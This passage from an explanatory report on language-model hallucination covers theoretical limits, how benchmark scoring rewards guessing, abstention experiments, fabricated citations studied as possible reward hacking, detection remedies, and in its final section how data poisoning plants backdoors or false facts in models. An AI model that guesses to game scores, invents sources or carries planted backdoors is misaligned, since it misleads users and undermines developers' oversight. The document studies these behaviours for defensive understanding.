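The diagonal argument also proves that errors exist, but it doesn't establish how often users will see them. A model could be wrong on infinitely many inputs that users will never enter, such as questions longer than a million words. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem, in which every model hallucinates under the same standard of truth, but still argues that the probability of encountering a hallucination can be made negligible.

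Xu and colleagues name some concrete tasks that are too hard for existing models. One is to list every string of n characters that uses only two letters. There are 2ⁿ of them, so a model whose running time grows more slowly than that can't finish the list once n is large enough. This limit is real, but it has little to do with most of the errors people complain about, since a task like looking up what PGGB stands for doesn't take exponential time.

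The two camps disagree about how to treat abstention. Xu and colleagues exempt a model that always declines. Their theorem covers models that may decline any number of questions but must eventually answer one from outside their training data. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) removes this exemption by counting silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. Its example is a request for a sentence that the model cannot generate. Refusing that request is unhelpful, but it isn't a false statement, and calling it a hallucination settles the dispute by definition. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as valid and conclude that hallucination is not "an inherent LLM deficiency". Kalai and Vempala had already warned readers not to take their own result as proof that hallucination is inevitable, despite their paper's title.

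### Does saying anything new mean hallucinating?

Das and Srivastava show that, within Kalai and Vempala's framework, giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination, even if calibration forces a model to hallucinate. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because all the training statements are true. They then prove that a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate.

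The reasoning needs two assumptions. True statements must be rare among all possible statements, and every unseen statement must be equally likely to be true, given the training data. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements will then mostly land on false ones. A model that bets heavily on one of them has no grounds for its choice and will probably pick a false one. If K is the largest possible number of facts and |U| is the number of unseen statements, then for a suitable failure probability ε,

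hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(ε|U|)) with probability at least 1 − ε

Suppose there are 1,000 unseen statements for every possible fact. Then, with 95% probability, at least 98% of the statements a model generates beyond its training data are false, whether or not the model is calibrated. A larger training set doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps generating statements that aren't in it.

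The result is strong because of how the framework defines truth. A fact is any statement that the source of the training text could produce, and everything else is a hallucination. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a correct sentence that Wikipedia could never contain would count as false. The result also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for claims about what strangers ate for lunch, but not for arithmetic, translation or conclusions that follow from known facts, which are what people want a model to produce. So the theorem does not imply that a new proof or summary is probably false.

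The experiments do little to close this gap. Das and Srivastava trained simple word-prediction models on 2,350 customer reviews, then asked human and machine judges whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed this test closely followed the innovation rate. But the test measured form, so a well-written review of a restaurant that doesn't exist would pass. Das and Srivastava also leave open whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

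### Search and the option to decline

A deployed chatbot, unlike the models in these proofs, can decline to answer and can often search for information.

A model that declines to answer more often than its training text has a larger δ. In the birthday example, a model could treat every prompt it saw answered in training just as the text does and say "I don't know" to the rest. It would make no errors, but it would abstain more often than the text, by about 20% of all responses, so δ would be about 0.20. Subtracting that from the singleton rate of 0.20 reduces the bound to about zero. Kalai and colleagues have therefore proved that a model can't both match its training text and avoid hallucination, but developers can choose not to match the text. Das and Srivastava's result also allows a model to avoid hallucination by abstaining, because a model that repeats an "I don't know" from its training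 data isn't innovating.

Post-training seems to make models less calibrated. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose confidence on a multiple-choice test was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. These measurements use the ordinary sense of calibration, so they are only suggestive here.

A search engine can easily find facts that are hard for a model to learn in pretraining, such as a birthday that appears on a single web page. Xu and colleagues accept that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information about the truth from outside its training examples, but they consider it an open question how well such help works at scale. Das and Srivastava suggest treating retrieved documents as an addition to the training data. On that view, search leaves fewer facts unseen, but the system can still hallucinate whenever it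 goes beyond the training data and the retrieved documents.

None of these proofs shows that a system that can search and decline to answer must hallucinate at any particular rate. They also do not show that such a system will work well, because the hypothetical model that never erred had a perfect record of what it had learned. A real model has to distinguish what it learned from what only sounds right, and its developers have to want it to decline when it can't. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage declining.

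## Why do models still guess after further training?

Post-training reduces hallucination, and developers can use it to teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess afterwards because developers choose between models, and between training methods, largely by test scores, and most tests give no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI released a first version of this argument in September 2025.

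### When a guess pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Guessing then scores better on average than declining to answer, because a guess may be right and declining always gets zero. Even a birthday guessed at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing has the higher expected score whatever the model believes about the answer, as long as some possible response would be marked correct.

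A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs L, a model whose chance of being right is p can expect

expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only when

p > L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of L = 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 60% likely to be right should therefore abstain, because answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average and abstaining earns 0. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. An ordinary accuracy test has no penalty, so its threshold is zero. Partial credit for abstaining can create the same incentive without negative marks. If errors earn nothing, 75% credit for "I don't know" has the same effect as a penalty of 3.

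The ranking of two OpenAI models depends on how they are scored. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. Accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it made more than three times as many errors. If each error lost a point, o4-mini would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. When Kalai and colleagues told both models always to give their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. So o4-mini's original lead came from guessing more often rather than from greater knowledge.

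Better models don't remove the incentive, because, as OpenAI points out, some questions can't be answered by a model of any size.

### What the main benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that appeared on four influential leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. The others included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions on which every model scored below 30% at the time. In SWE-bench, where models try to fix real software bugs, a model that submits a failed patch gets the same score as one that admits it couldn't find a fix.

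Even the WildBench benchmark may favour guessing. A language model grades each response to a real user's request on a ten-point scale. The instructions tell it to give 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, which would probably include "I don't know", but 5 or 6 to a "fair" response that contains factual errors or hallucinations.

The survey covers prominent leaderboards, and some less prominent tests do reward abstention. One test of social bias describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. Google and OpenAI both publish results on several of the ten benchmarks, so developers clearly pay attention to them. But Kalai and colleagues don't document a case in which a developer rejected a more cautious model because it scored lower. It is reasonable to infer that test scores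 influence training decisions, but this is the least directly supported part of the argument.

### Telling the model how it will be scored

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. The model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

They tried this on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four models. They also tested a simple check against hallucination, in which each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The software kept the first answer if they agreed and otherwise returned "I don't know". The table gives the average score without the check and then with it.

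| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

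Under ordinary scoring, the check cut Grok 4's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.36. The scores also imply that it cut wrong answers from about 47% of questions to 15%, which accuracy does not measure. A developer who looked only at accuracy would drop the check. When the prompt stated the rule, the check improved the score of every model at every penalty tested, and Grok 4's score with no penalty rose from 0.49 to 0.51.

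That last gain is less impressive than it looks because it came from a different check. With no penalty, the stated rule meant the model should never abstain, so Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. This check never withheld an answer, so it couldn't lose accuracy that way. The table also shows that, with a penalty, the original check was worthwhile even when the prompt didn't mention the penalty, raising Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.21. Stating the rule without any check raised the score from 0.02 to 0.22.

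At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

Kalai and colleagues call the experiment stylised. They used default settings and didn't equalise costs, so it doesn't compare the four models fairly. They also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, which makes ordinary questions more realistic than open rubrics. A scheme with only three outcomes (correct, incorrect and abstain) has no category for a useful hedge such as "I would guess 1912".

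### Models often ignore the stated stakes

An open rubric tests a model's judgement only if the model applies it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on three sets of questions, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every question. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, and explicitly telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

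Wang and colleagues then used software, rather than the models themselves, to decide when to abstain. It compared each model's stated confidence with the threshold and withheld the answer if the confidence was too low. On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 and above. GPT-5-mini, for example, went from −0.54 to −0.09. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. The scores alone don't prove that. Every model still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining, so almost any rule that withholds more answers will help on questions this hard.

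Small open-weight models respond to the wording of the prompt far more than to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the rule from Kalai and colleagues. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line in place, and also lowered it slightly without the line.

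Moon also told the models how likely their own answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare that number with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did noticeably better at this, but raising the threshold still barely changed how often they abstained on real questions.

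Further training on the rule gave inconsistent results. Moon trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, to abstain correctly at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at an easier threshold of 30%, which it hadn't seen in training. At 75% it answered about 1% of questions, but more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words". The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, though Moon ran that test only once.

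These results conflict somewhat with those of Kalai and colleagues, whose four models mostly abstained more as the threshold rose. Moon's models were much smaller, and Wang and colleagues used different prompts and questions. In all three studies, models answered too often when errors were heavily penalized. Moon's result also shows that counting abstentions can be a misleading way to measure progress, because a model can learn to say "I abstain" without learning when to say it.

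### What happens inside a model

If a model guesses because it can't detect the gaps in its knowledge, better incentives will do little to stop it. Researchers have looked for signs of such detection in models' internal activity, often by searching for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable concept. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier analyses that traced some hallucinations to misfires of the mechanism models use to recognise an entity, such as a person. On this account, a familiar name can set off an answer even if the model never learned the relevant fact. For example, Adam Kalai's name appears on many papers, so a model might recognise it without having learned his birthday.

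Recognising a name doesn't explain the whole decision to answer. Nguyen and colleagues studied that decision in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from five families. They used questions with no known answer, reading passages that don't contain the answer and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed, along with answerable questions for comparison. Just before the model writes its first token, they compared the score of the likeliest token that begins an answer with that of the likeliest token that begins an abstention:

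margin = top answer score − top abstention score

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. Its sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

The margin helped distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. In a pair with one of each, it was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time. But it was zero or positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, with a range from 11% to 41% across the models.

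To find which components affect whether a model answers or abstains, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one. They trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, first while pushing them all open and then while pushing them all closed. The components that mattered, a median of 5.2%, were those whose gates resisted the push. Those that favour answering tend to sit in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining tend to sit in later ones and often act too late or too weakly to reverse the decision.

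When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the components that favour abstaining by up to three times, the share of unanswerable questions that the models tried to answer fell from 29.6% to 19.7%. But wrongful abstentions on answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%, so the models had become more cautious but no better at telling which questions they could answer. Amplifying the components that favour answering had the opposite effect. Even when the researchers amplified the abstention components a thousandfold, the models still answered some unanswerable questions.

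Removing the components that favour answering turned abstentions into answers in 31.7% of cases and answers into abstentions in only 3.4%. If early components simply pushed the model to answer and late ones held it back, abstentions should have increased. The removal also made the margin much worse at separating questions the model can answer from those it can't. These components evidently help the model tell which questions it can answer, as well as pushing it to answer.

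Nguyen and colleagues found the clearest evidence of unused information when they trained a small classifier on the activity of these components. Its decisions about whether to answer were correct in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 percentage points more than decisions based on the model's own margin. Missing information is therefore only part of the problem with unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues didn't study wrong answers to answerable questions, which include most of the errors on SimpleQA. They also examined only post-trained models, so their results can't show whether the way tests are scored produced the imbalance.

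### Do fake citations come from the reward for looking well sourced?

Invented references allow a more direct test of the incentive, because an answer with fake references looks as well supported as one with real ones until somebody checks. Naboulsi asked whether models learn to exploit this in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026). Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track. Naboulsi registered the predictions and most of the analysis before querying any model.

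The study used 900 questions on US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third asked for well-known works, a third for real but obscure works, and a third for works that don't exist. The study tested twelve open-weight models, from three families at four stages of training, ranging from pretraining alone to the finished model. Each model received every question under four prompts, including a neutral one and one that asked for at least two citations.

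Asking for citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated reference from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models. In models with only pretraining, it lowered the share from 9.0% to 0.8%. The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points. This figure includes corrections Naboulsi made after finding that the software had accepted many doubtful references as real. The procedure as registered gives a difference of 33.5 points. A prompt that asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

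The pretrained models seldom cited anything, so their low rates don't show that they avoid making up references. Naboulsi later added three more models. One of them, the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated references in 47.8% of answers to the neutral prompt and 71.7% when asked for citations.

The prompt changed but the model's parameters didn't, so its knowledge stayed the same, and missing knowledge alone can't explain the jump. Reward hacking could explain it. Another possibility is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that complies with a request for sources it doesn't have will invent them, whether or not training ever rewarded fake sources in particular.

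Naboulsi designed the questions about obscure works to help separate missing knowledge from incentive as causes of fabrication. A model is unlikely to recall an obscure work and can't recall one that doesn't exist, so questions about either are about equally hard for it. If fabrication came only from missing knowledge, the model should fabricate about equally often on both. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on the obscure questions, where a real answer exists and the incentive to guess is greatest. Post-training raised fabrication on those questions from 4.8% to 56.7%, but it raised it about as steeply for well-known works. With the first twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen models it had an 83% chance, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

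The timing also suggests that rewards alone don't explain the rise. Most of it was already present after the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates example answers, before any training on preferences or rewards. The examples might favour answers with many references, but the study didn't test that.

Naboulsi showed that a careless judge would reward the behaviour. A simple program trained on surface features of citations, not on whether they were real, rated the finished model's answer above the pretrained model's in 86% of pairs. This preference almost disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations, so the program was mainly rewarding quantity. The exact fabrication rates are somewhat uncertain, because the automated judge missed about a fifth of the fake references in a sample that only Naboulsi labelled.

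### Has different scoring changed the models?

Some researchers have tested the incentive account directly by changing the reward during training to see whether the model abstains more. Moon describes work by Mohamadi and others in which models trained for one particular penalty made better decisions at high penalties than software that applied a threshold from outside the model. A single model that was given the penalty only in its prompt responded weakly to it. Another group found that reinforcement learning with an option to abstain can produce a model that always abstains. Training rewards can clearly change how often a model guesses, but they don't reliably teach it when to guess.

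It is harder to tell whether public scoring has had the same effect on commercial models. Some of that scoring has changed; Kalai and colleagues point to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic used a net score like the one on AA-Omniscience.

Results on AA-Omniscience are mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was much less likely than Gemini 3 Pro to give a wrong answer when it lacked the right one, while GPT-5.5 was slightly more likely to do so than GPT-5. Both companies' models took the same public test with the same penalty, so the penalty alone can't explain the difference. New models also differ from their predecessors in size, data and training methods, any of which could change how often they guess.

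GPT-5-mini is some evidence against the strongest version of the incentive account. OpenAI released it even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so a developer can accept a lower headline score in return for far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues did not expect a separate hallucination test to be enough, because accuracy tests outnumber it. The mixed results on AA-Omniscience therefore fit their account, but they are equally consistent with public scoring having little influence on how developers train their models.

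## What reduces hallucination, and what remains?

Developers and deployers can reduce hallucination without waiting for better incentives in training. They can let a model search the web, give it longer to reason, compare several of its answers, teach it to decline to answer, or have software or a person check what it writes. Each remedy works under some conditions but leaves some errors.

### Web search on easy and hard questions

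Retrieval lets a model read a fact instead of recalling it, which nearly solves the problem on short factual questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that GPT-5-thinking with web search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right, and that about 3% of SimpleQA's items are probably faulty.

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives separate scores for answering from memory and answering with search. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The gap was larger for Claude, which had the lower memory score, but the two parts of the test use different questions, so the gaps don't cleanly measure how much search helps.

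Models can also do well on long answers. On FActScore, which splits a long answer into separate facts and checks each one, OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of about 1% for GPT-5-thinking with browsing and 3.7% without it. But on HalluHard, the same model without search had a hallucination rate of 64.8%. That result contradicts a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that language models no longer hallucinate, which The Decoder reported in *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

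Fan and colleagues designed their benchmark to stay hard for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from little-known papers with 5 to 30 citations. After each answer, a second language model generates a follow-up question based on the conversation so far, for three turns in total. The model under test must cite a source for each factual claim.

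A judging model then extracts individual claims, looks up the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if its reference is wrong or the source doesn't support it. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 questions from each of the first three subjects and checked up to five claims per answer. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge instead marks a whole answer as hallucinated if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. The average in the last row therefore combines percentages of hallucinated claims with percentages of hallucinated programming answers.

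| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Web search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate to 30.2%, the lowest of any configuration tested. Most of the improvement came from research and medicine. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on legal questions, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming.

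These percentages are not shares of false statements. A true claim attached to the wrong paper counts as a hallucination, and models without search had to cite from memory, which is a harsh test. (A lawyer who files a correct statement of law with the wrong case behind it would still be in trouble.)

### Real sources that don't support the claim

On the research questions, search cut Opus 4.5's faulty references from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%. Claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. The second drop is larger in percentage points but smaller in proportion. Subtracting the faulty references from the overall hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a sound reference for something it doesn't support:

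Opus 4.5: 84.0 − 38.6 = 45.4% without search, 29.6 − 7.0 = 22.6% with search

GPT-5.2-thinking: 75.3 − 28.1 = 47.2% without search, 52.6 − 6.4 = 46.2% with search

Search fixed most of GPT-5.2-thinking's references but hardly changed how often it cited a real source for something the source didn't support. This kind of error is harder to catch because finding it requires reading the source, while anyone can find out in a minute that a paper doesn't exist.

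Fan and colleagues explain part of this by noting that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from search results. Claude also cited more encyclopaedic sources, while GPT cited more research papers, so some of Opus 4.5's lead may come from choosing sources that are easier to read. Better tools could fix the PDF problem, but not the problem of web pages that are wrong or were planted to mislead the model.

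When answers need citations, models hallucinate more in longer conversations. A model takes its own earlier answers as input, and between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a first answer reappeared later. In programming, the hallucination rate fell from turn to turn, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

The models in these tests date from 2025. Newer ones may well do better, since GPT-5.2 averaged 58.8% without thinking or search, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5. But that trend isn't enough to predict how much better, or on which subjects.

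### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before its final answer, which gives it a chance to drop a claim that conflicts with something else it wrote. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning off and 28.8% at the lowest reasoning setting. More reasoning beyond that did not steadily lower the rate, which was 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one.

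Opus 4.5's hallucination rate stayed at about 45% however long it reasoned, but its answers contained more claims when it reasoned longer. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, the number of claims the judge extracted rose from 1,184 to 1,454, and the number hallucinated rose from about 547 to about 651. A reader would therefore have had about a hundred more unsupported claims to deal with at the highest setting.

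Later models show small gains too. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models against artificial worlds whose true state the testers know. It reports that, on its twelve hardest grid-world tasks, thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.6's average hallucination rate from 19.5% to 17.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 20.0% to 17.9%. o3 had the lowest rate, 15.5%, compared with 17.1% for GPT-5.5, which is about a year newer.

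Reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday, and it can also lead the model to repeat a common misconception. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, gave eleven models 817 multiple-choice questions about such misconceptions. The models answered 12.8% wrongly when asked directly and 13.1% when told to reason first.

### Asking the same question several times

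DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday were a warning sign that software could have detected without knowing the right one. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues applied to hallucination in 2024, turns this idea into a number. The software samples several answers and groups those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, then

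semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Three different dates give an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.1. Three identical dates give zero, even if the date is wrong, so the method can't catch a model that repeats the same mistake.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, shows how this happens when sources conflict. Her software scored each answer from zero to one on three measures: agreement among three samples (A), stability when the question was reworded (P), and word overlap with the supplied text (C). It blocked an answer if

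1 − (A + P + C)/3 > 0.55

Hintsanen then gave the models two contradictory sources, so the right response was to abstain. GPT-4o picked one source and consistently answered from it. The lowest values she reports for such answers are 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, which give a score of 0.54, just under the limit. The software let through seven of the ten answers. A plain instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient stopped all ten, but it also made the model decline one of the ten questions it could have answered. The test is tiny and the models are old, but the weakness follows from the method, because an answer copied from one of two conflicting sources is stable and well supported by the text.

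Detectors also tend to perform better in the papers that introduce them than in later tests. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, using two open-weight models. The detectors gave higher scores to answers that openly expressed uncertainty than to confident errors. When a paper counts both as hallucinations, its results therefore include hedges that any reader could spot without a detector. Only 23% of the papers they audited distinguished detecting hallucinations from estimating uncertainty. The problem grows as developers train models to hedge, because the remaining errors are then mostly confident ones, which these detectors score lower.

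Correction methods had a similar weakness. They worked far better on errors that some rewording of the question could fix than on errors that persisted through every rewording. These persistent errors were still the hardest to correct, even with outside knowledge. Signals from inside the model were better for detecting them than signals from its text, but a deployer that rents a commercial model usually can't see the internal signals.

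### The price of abstention

To train a model to abstain, developers can collect questions it gets wrong and make "I don't know" the target answer, or they can reward abstaining more than answering wrongly. Moon's experiments showed that the learned behavior may not carry over to a new threshold or wording. Even when it does, the model withholds some correct answers along with the wrong ones.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured that loss in *I-CALM*, using prompts instead of training. Whenever a model abstained, they made it give its best guess to see how many correct answers it had withheld. The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a question set that emphasises little-known facts. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

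| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, of answers given | Wrong, of all questions | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | ≈52% | ≈45% |
| Software withholds low-confidence answers | 56.4% | 32.3% | ≈18% | ≈38% |
| Model told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | ≈6% | ≈23% |

Going from the first row to the second avoids almost five wrong answers for every correct one lost, but going from the second to the third loses about 1.3 correct answers for every wrong one avoided. The second step is worthwhile only if an error does more than 1.3 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Even in the third row, more than a fifth of the answers are wrong. The three rows come from different methods, so they only approximate a single curve, but its shape makes sense because giving up the least confident answers loses the fewest correct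 ones.

The number of correct answers lost for each error avoided also depends on the model's initial accuracy. Şenol had models list the information a question required, rate their confidence in each item and answer only if the average was at least 0.9. The models answered 87.6% of the questions, and wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions. Correct answers fell from 86.9% to about 78.6%, so the models lost roughly two correct answers for each error avoided. When a model is right most of the time, most of the answers it withholds will also be right unless its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones very accurately.

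Deployers also can't count on an instruction to have the same effect on different models. Zong and colleagues told three models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama-3-8B 0.2%.

Models also tend to misjudge when to abstain. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models often declined to answer about the invented items and guessed about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training data contains just enough about an obscure work to prompt an answer, but too little to get it right.

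### Checking by software and by people

A separate model can check an answer after it is generated. An older system called SAFE splits the answer into claims, runs a web search for each and has a model judge the results. SAFE uses only short search-engine snippets, so it can miss evidence in a table or footnote. Fan and colleagues' judge reads the full text and decides when to stop searching.

They compared these systems with two postgraduate students on ten answers containing more than 120 claims. On whether a source supported a claim, SAFE agreed with the students' consensus 81.8% of the time, and the new judge agreed with it 87.9% of the time. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. With about twelve claims per answer, the new judge still differed from the consensus on an average of one or two claims in each. That is good enough to compare models, because many of the mistakes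 average out, but averaging doesn't help a reader who relies on one particular claim.

People are more accurate checkers, but they are slow. The students took about ten hours to check the ten answers because they had to understand the papers first. Few people who use a chatbot to save time will spend an hour checking its reply.

Fluent errors are also easy to overlook. One claim in HalluHard described SimpleQA as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper is real and the description sounds plausible, but SimpleQA's creators wanted questions whose answers would not change over time. Even the easiest check, whether a cited work exists, often fails. Zhao and colleagues followed unmatched references from preprints into journals and found that most remained in the published versions. A rule that "a human must review the output" achieves little unless the reviewer has the time, the expertise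 and access to the sources.

### Where the remedies are good enough

With search, current models are good enough to find papers, court cases or guidelines for someone who will then read them, and to answer quick factual questions when a mistake would do little harm. Hallucinations are easier to catch in programming, because a call to a function that doesn't exist fails as soon as someone runs that line, although a call to a real function that does the wrong thing may not. Models are not reliable enough to summarise case law or medical guidance for someone who won't check the sources. In the best configuration on HalluHard, roughly three in ten claims failed in each of those subjects.

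Combining remedies helps, but probably by less than multiplying their success rates suggests. If search leaves 30% of claims unsupported and a checker catches 80% of unsupported claims, only 6% should remain, provided that the checker is equally likely to catch every error. The results from Hintsanen and Kim and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because several methods miss confident and consistent errors. A checker that reads the same misleading web page as the model may also make the same mistake.

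No provider can promise a residual hallucination rate, because the rate depends on the questions and instructions as well as the model. GPT-5-thinking's rate was 3.7% on one test and 64.8% on another, and users will ask things that neither test covers. A deployer can measure the rate in its own use by checking a random sample of answers. If 300 answers contain no errors, the deployer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Checking that many answers at the students' pace would take about 300 hours, and the deployer would have to repeat the check whenever the provider changed the model or users began asking different questions.

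## How does data poisoning work, and how little of it is enough?

A deployer who measures hallucination by sampling answers assumes that nobody has tampered with the model. In experiments, tampering has taken surprisingly little text. For example, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. Attacks that are more useful to an attacker seem to need more, and the models pretrained in these experiments were all smaller than the leading commercial ones.

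### Points of entry

Posting poisoned text on the public web requires the least access, because an attacker can do it without knowing how a developer trains its models. But the developer may never collect the text, or may filter it out.

To poison the example answers used in fine-tuning, an attacker needs access to the developer's supply of them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers often buy this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have done less work on how practical this would be. Fine-tuning datasets are small, so a few examples can have a large effect. The paper cites an experiment by Wan and others in which about 100 poisoned examples made a model treat chosen words as negative.

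To poison preference data, an attacker needs access to the people who compare answers or to their recorded judgements. Rando and Tramèr showed that this can plant a backdoor. The poisoned judgements distort the reward model, and reinforcement learning then passes the distortion on to the language model.

An attacker can also download an open-weight model, alter it and publish the copy, but then has to get somebody to use it. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's parameters inserted false biomedical facts without reducing its performance on other biomedical tasks. The researchers tested this with 1,025 false facts. This attack changes the parameters directly and not the training data, so it isn't data poisoning as defined here, but a user of the altered copy would see the same kind of false answer.

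### What the attacker wants

The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs depends on their aim, which might be to make a model worse at everything, plant a particular falsehood or bias, or install a backdoor.

General damage depends on the share of the training data that is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of the data was poisoned. They then compared the models' perplexity on clean text. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones. The damage roughly followed a power law:

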